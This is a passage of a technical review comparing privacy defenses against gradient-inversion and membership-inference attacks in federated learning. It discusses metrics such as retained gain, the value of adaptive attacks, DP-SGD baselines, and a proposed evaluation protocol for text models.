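InstaHide protected the average photo best at every batch size, but with 16 photos per gradient, pruning protected the worst-hit photo slightly better. MixUp leaked more than no defense at that batch size, probably because the attacker had more information. To let the attacker undo the blending of photos, Huang and colleagues gave it gradients from 20 passes over the data and told it how the photos had been mixed. A fair comparison should give the attacker the same number of gradients against every defense.

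With 32 photos per gradient, this InstaHide setting dominates pruning at 95%, 99% and 99.9%. It doesn't dominate 90% pruning, which leaked more but was more accurate, at 90.6%.

### Why one combined score is a value judgment

Feng and colleagues conclude that GHOST, their word-replacement defense, has the best trade-off between privacy and utility. When no defense is best on both, supporting that conclusion requires specifying how much utility a given gain in privacy is worth.

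Suppose a researcher scores each defense by adding its accuracy and LPIPS with weights $w$ and $1-w$. In the tests by Huang and colleagues with 32 photos per gradient, the undefended classifier had an accuracy of 0.934 and an average LPIPS of 0.45, while combining InstaHide with 90% pruning gave 0.861 and 0.73. With equal weights, the combined defense scores 0.80 and the undefended classifier 0.69. The ranking flips at $w = 0.79$, and with 90% of the weight on accuracy, the undefended classifier scores 0.89 and the combined defense 0.85.

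Weighting the scores equally makes 0.01 of LPIPS count as much as one percentage point of accuracy, and there is no particular reason to believe it should. Multiplying the scores or taking their harmonic mean also sets a trade-off between them, but one that is harder to see. Clients can choose their own trade-off only if the paper reports both scores.

### Retained gain

A utility score is easier to interpret next to the model's score before training. Retained gain, the share of the improvement that survives a defense, uses both:

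$$R = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{undefended}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

The table applies this to the GHOST tests on BERT-base-uncased. Each cell for a defense gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the retained gain.

| Test set | Before training | No defense | Noise of 0.05 | 99% pruning | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.56 (8%) | 0.90 (95%) | 0.82 (74%) |
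| Tweets | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.39 (24%) | 0.69 (86%) | 0.63 (73%) |
| Yahoo questions | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.55 (81%) | 0.60 (91%) | 0.60 (91%) |

On the film reviews, the model trained with noise kept 61% of the undefended model's accuracy but only 8% of its gain from training. The same noise preserved most of the gain on the Yahoo questions.

Small test sets make retained gain imprecise. On the film reviews, GHOST's accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.05. Dividing that by the total gain of 0.39 gives a margin of 14 percentage points for retained gain, even if the other two accuracies are exact, so the retained gain could be anywhere from 60% to 88%.

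The starting score matters too. On the tweets, the untrained model scored below the one-third expected from guessing, and measuring gains from that low score makes every defense look better. Measuring from one-third instead lowers the share of the gain retained under noise from 24% to 13%.

F1 causes a larger problem, because the retained gain depends on which class the untrained model happens to predict. With GHOST, DeBERTa-v3-base reached an F1 of 0.76 on the film reviews, compared with 0.94 without a defense. The untrained model already had an F1 of 0.70, so only 25% of the gain from training remained. In accuracy, 38% remained. If the untrained model had answered "negative" every time, its F1 would have been 0 and the retained gain 81%, with exactly the same trained models. Accuracy and MCC largely avoid this problem.

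For models that write text, the calculation should use loss instead of perplexity. On the Enron emails, GPT-2's perplexity was 3,540 before fine-tuning, 11.05 after undefended fine-tuning and 19.12 with GHOST. In perplexity, the retained gain is 99.8%, because the huge starting value swamps the difference between 11 and 19. In loss it is 90%:

$$R = \frac{8.17 - 2.95}{8.17 - 2.40} = 0.90$$

However, the starting loss is implausibly high, which also inflates this figure. The next table keeps the two fine-tuned losses fixed and varies only the starting loss.

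| Loss before fine-tuning | Perplexity | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8.17 (published) | 3,540 | 90% |
| 5.0 | 148 | 79% |
| 4.0 | 55 | 66% |
| 3.5 | 33 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 20 | 8% |

The worst case in the GHOST tests is Llama-2-13b on news text, where perplexity was 58.65 with GHOST and 3.30 without. The defended model therefore typically gave the correct word a probability 18 times lower. Yet it still kept 68% of the undefended model's reduction in loss if both are measured from the published starting perplexity of 28,200. Until someone measures a believable starting loss, the increase in loss over the undefended model is the safer figure.

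### Five defenses against membership inference

The most thorough attempt at a fair comparison concerns membership inference, where the attacker only guesses who was in the training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used CIFAR-10 to retest five defenses that offer no mathematical guarantee, and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

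Part of the error came from averaging over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues measured how often an attacker could identify training photos while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the photos not used in training. For undefended models, the rate was 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed photo. Finding that photo took 20,000 trained models. To reduce the training needed, they instead planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models per defense.

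Which canaries work well depends on the defense. Mislabeled photos usually worked well, but not against SELENA, which protects each photo by learning from models that never trained on it. The attack identified only 13.8% of them. When each mislabeled photo had a near-duplicate in the data, the rate rose to 52.7%, because the label leaked through the duplicate. Another defense, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked like the most private of the five on average but was the second-least private on canaries.

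A fair comparison also needs attacks suited to each defense. The defense HAMP scrambles a model's confidence scores. The standard attack, which relies on those scores, identified only 2.1% of members. An attack that used only the predicted labels did almost three times as well.

The original evaluations had compared their defenses with DP-SGD models whose accuracy was below 80%. Aerni and colleagues then built stronger baselines by tuning DP-SGD to reach 88% and 91% accuracy. They used so little noise that ε was above 3,000 in one case and above 100 million in the other, which is too high to give a useful privacy guarantee. Yet the defenses with accuracy similar to the 91% baseline leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two defenses were slightly more accurate than either baseline, at 92% to 93%, but leaked far more.

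### Does the lesson hold for reconstruction?

The attacker in those tests sees only the finished model, while a federated server may see every update. A finished model mixes the effects of many photos and thousands of noisy steps, so weak noise can hide a single photo in it. The gradient of one short text isn't diluted this way. In the GRAB tests, noise that ruined a BERT classifier still left much of the text recoverable. The warnings about averages, weak attacks and weak baselines should also apply to reconstruction, but lightly noised DP-SGD may not work as well against it.

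Luo, Yau and Song, in *SVDefense*, later tested the warning about weak attacks on images of handwritten digits. They attacked five defenses, first with a fixed attack and then with one adapted to each defense. *CENSOR* (2025) and PRECODE were new to this comparison. CENSOR replaces the gradient with one sampled at right angles to it, and PRECODE gives the model an extra layer with random outputs. Soteria and DGP are variants of pruning. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (higher means more leakage).

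| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| CENSOR | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| DGP | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| 90% pruning | 12.9 | 36.1 |

PRECODE looked best against the fixed attack but was worst against the adapted one. The pruning result also casts doubt on the curve by Huang and colleagues, whose attack compared whole gradients without leaving out the pruned entries. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same problem in attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model, where simple changes to the attack recovered substantially more. GRAB's recovery of text from pruned gradients also suggests that a fixed attack can make a defense look stronger than it is.

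A mathematical safety condition can miss adaptation as well. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat noise, pruning and Soteria as functions that turn a gradient $g$ into a defended gradient $C(g)$. They set one condition for utility and a separate one for safety, which avoids a combined score. For safety, they show that the reconstruction error is at least

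$$\frac{1}{l_g}\,\lVert C(g) - g\rVert$$

where $l_g$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. This holds for an attacker who looks for an input whose exact gradient is $C(g)$. A client that simply doubled its gradient would get a positive lower bound, but an attacker who knew about the doubling could halve it and recover everything.

There is less evidence on the DP-SGD baseline. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) tuned DP-SGD to lose as little accuracy as possible, and still found that stopping even a weak reconstruction attack on small training sets took enough noise to damage the model badly. Like the attacks Aerni and colleagues tested, this one used finished models, so their encouraging result doesn't seem to extend even to all attacks of that kind. The preprint version of *SVDefense* (2025) tested the learned attack against Gaussian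 and Laplace noise at a single scale of 0.1, which is the kind of untuned baseline that Aerni and colleagues criticize. No one seems to have repeated Aerni and colleagues' whole test on text gradients, with adapted attacks, results for the worst-hit texts, and DP-SGD tuned to match each defense's utility.

### A noise sweep on vision transformers

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) plots a more recent curve for vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Clients fine-tuned the model through LoRA, and the server also had them train position vectors in every layer. The gradients of these vectors helped the attack put the patches in order. For single CIFAR-10 photos without a defense, using these gradients raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed photos from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels.

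For the sweep, they ran complete federated training on unevenly distributed data at several strengths of clipping and noise, and plotted accuracy against reconstruction quality. Both fell as the clipping and noise grew stronger. The leakage and utility scores come from the same federated set-up, unlike those in the GHOST tests.

Clipping and noise need their own settings, as a separate test shows. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the attack scored 0.79 without a defense, 0.77 with clipping alone, 0.31 with noise of 0.01 and 0.03 with noise of 0.1. By the same measure, the attack on undefended gradients weakened as training went on, as LAMP did on BERT.

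The sweep used a fixed attack, and Badiya and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open problem. Leakage may therefore be higher at every noise level than the sweep measured.

### A protocol for text

The following steps would let a client compare noise, pruning, word replacement and any new defense for a language model.

1. Choose one model, one collection of private text like the clients' own, and one way of training. Attack the gradients that this training produces, at several points during training. Test single-text gradients too, and report them separately as a stress test.
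2. Assume that the attacker knows the defense and its settings. Run the strongest available attacks in their original form and in a version adapted to each defense, and keep the higher score. The adapted version should skip pruned entries, allow for noise, combine repeated gradients and try to undo word replacement.
3. Run each adjustable defense at five or more settings, from almost harmless to clearly damaging, and publish every point. GHOST would appear as a single point.
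4. Tune DP-SGD as carefully as the new defense. For each competing defense, use the most noise that still matches its utility, and report ε even if it is meaningless. Add a second baseline with an ε small enough to guarantee something.
5. Report the utility of the untrained model, the undefended model and the best constant answer, then compute retained gain from accuracy, MCC or loss. Exclude padding from the loss.
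6. Estimate what an attacker could score without the gradient by having a model guess from similar public text. Report ROUGE-2 and the recovery of names and diagnoses alongside ROUGE-1.
7. Report the share of texts recovered in full and the worst-hit texts as well as the average. Add canaries suited to the defense. Against noise, these could be short texts with rare names. Against GHOST, they could be sentences whose substitutes could each stand for only a few original words.
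8. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds, and repeat the attack with new starting points and new samples of text. Where an attack returns several candidates, choose the one whose gradient fits best, as a real attacker would have to.
9. Fix the minimum utility or the maximum leakage before looking at the results, and compare the defenses there.

The number of texts matters most for step 7. If an attack fully recovers none of 64 randomly chosen texts, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, or 460 notes for a hospital with 10,000. *CENSOR* tested ten images per dataset and kept the best of four attempts on each. With ten images, the true rate could be as high as 26% even if the attack recovered none. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no recoveries.

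At the speed of Li and Li's attack on GPT-2, testing 3,000 long reviews would take 34 to 69 hours per setting on a consumer graphics card. Researchers could save time by mapping the whole curve with 64 texts per setting and then running the full test only on the settings that meet the limit from step 9. They should draw new texts for the full test, because a setting chosen for its low leakage on the first 64 may have leaked little by chance.
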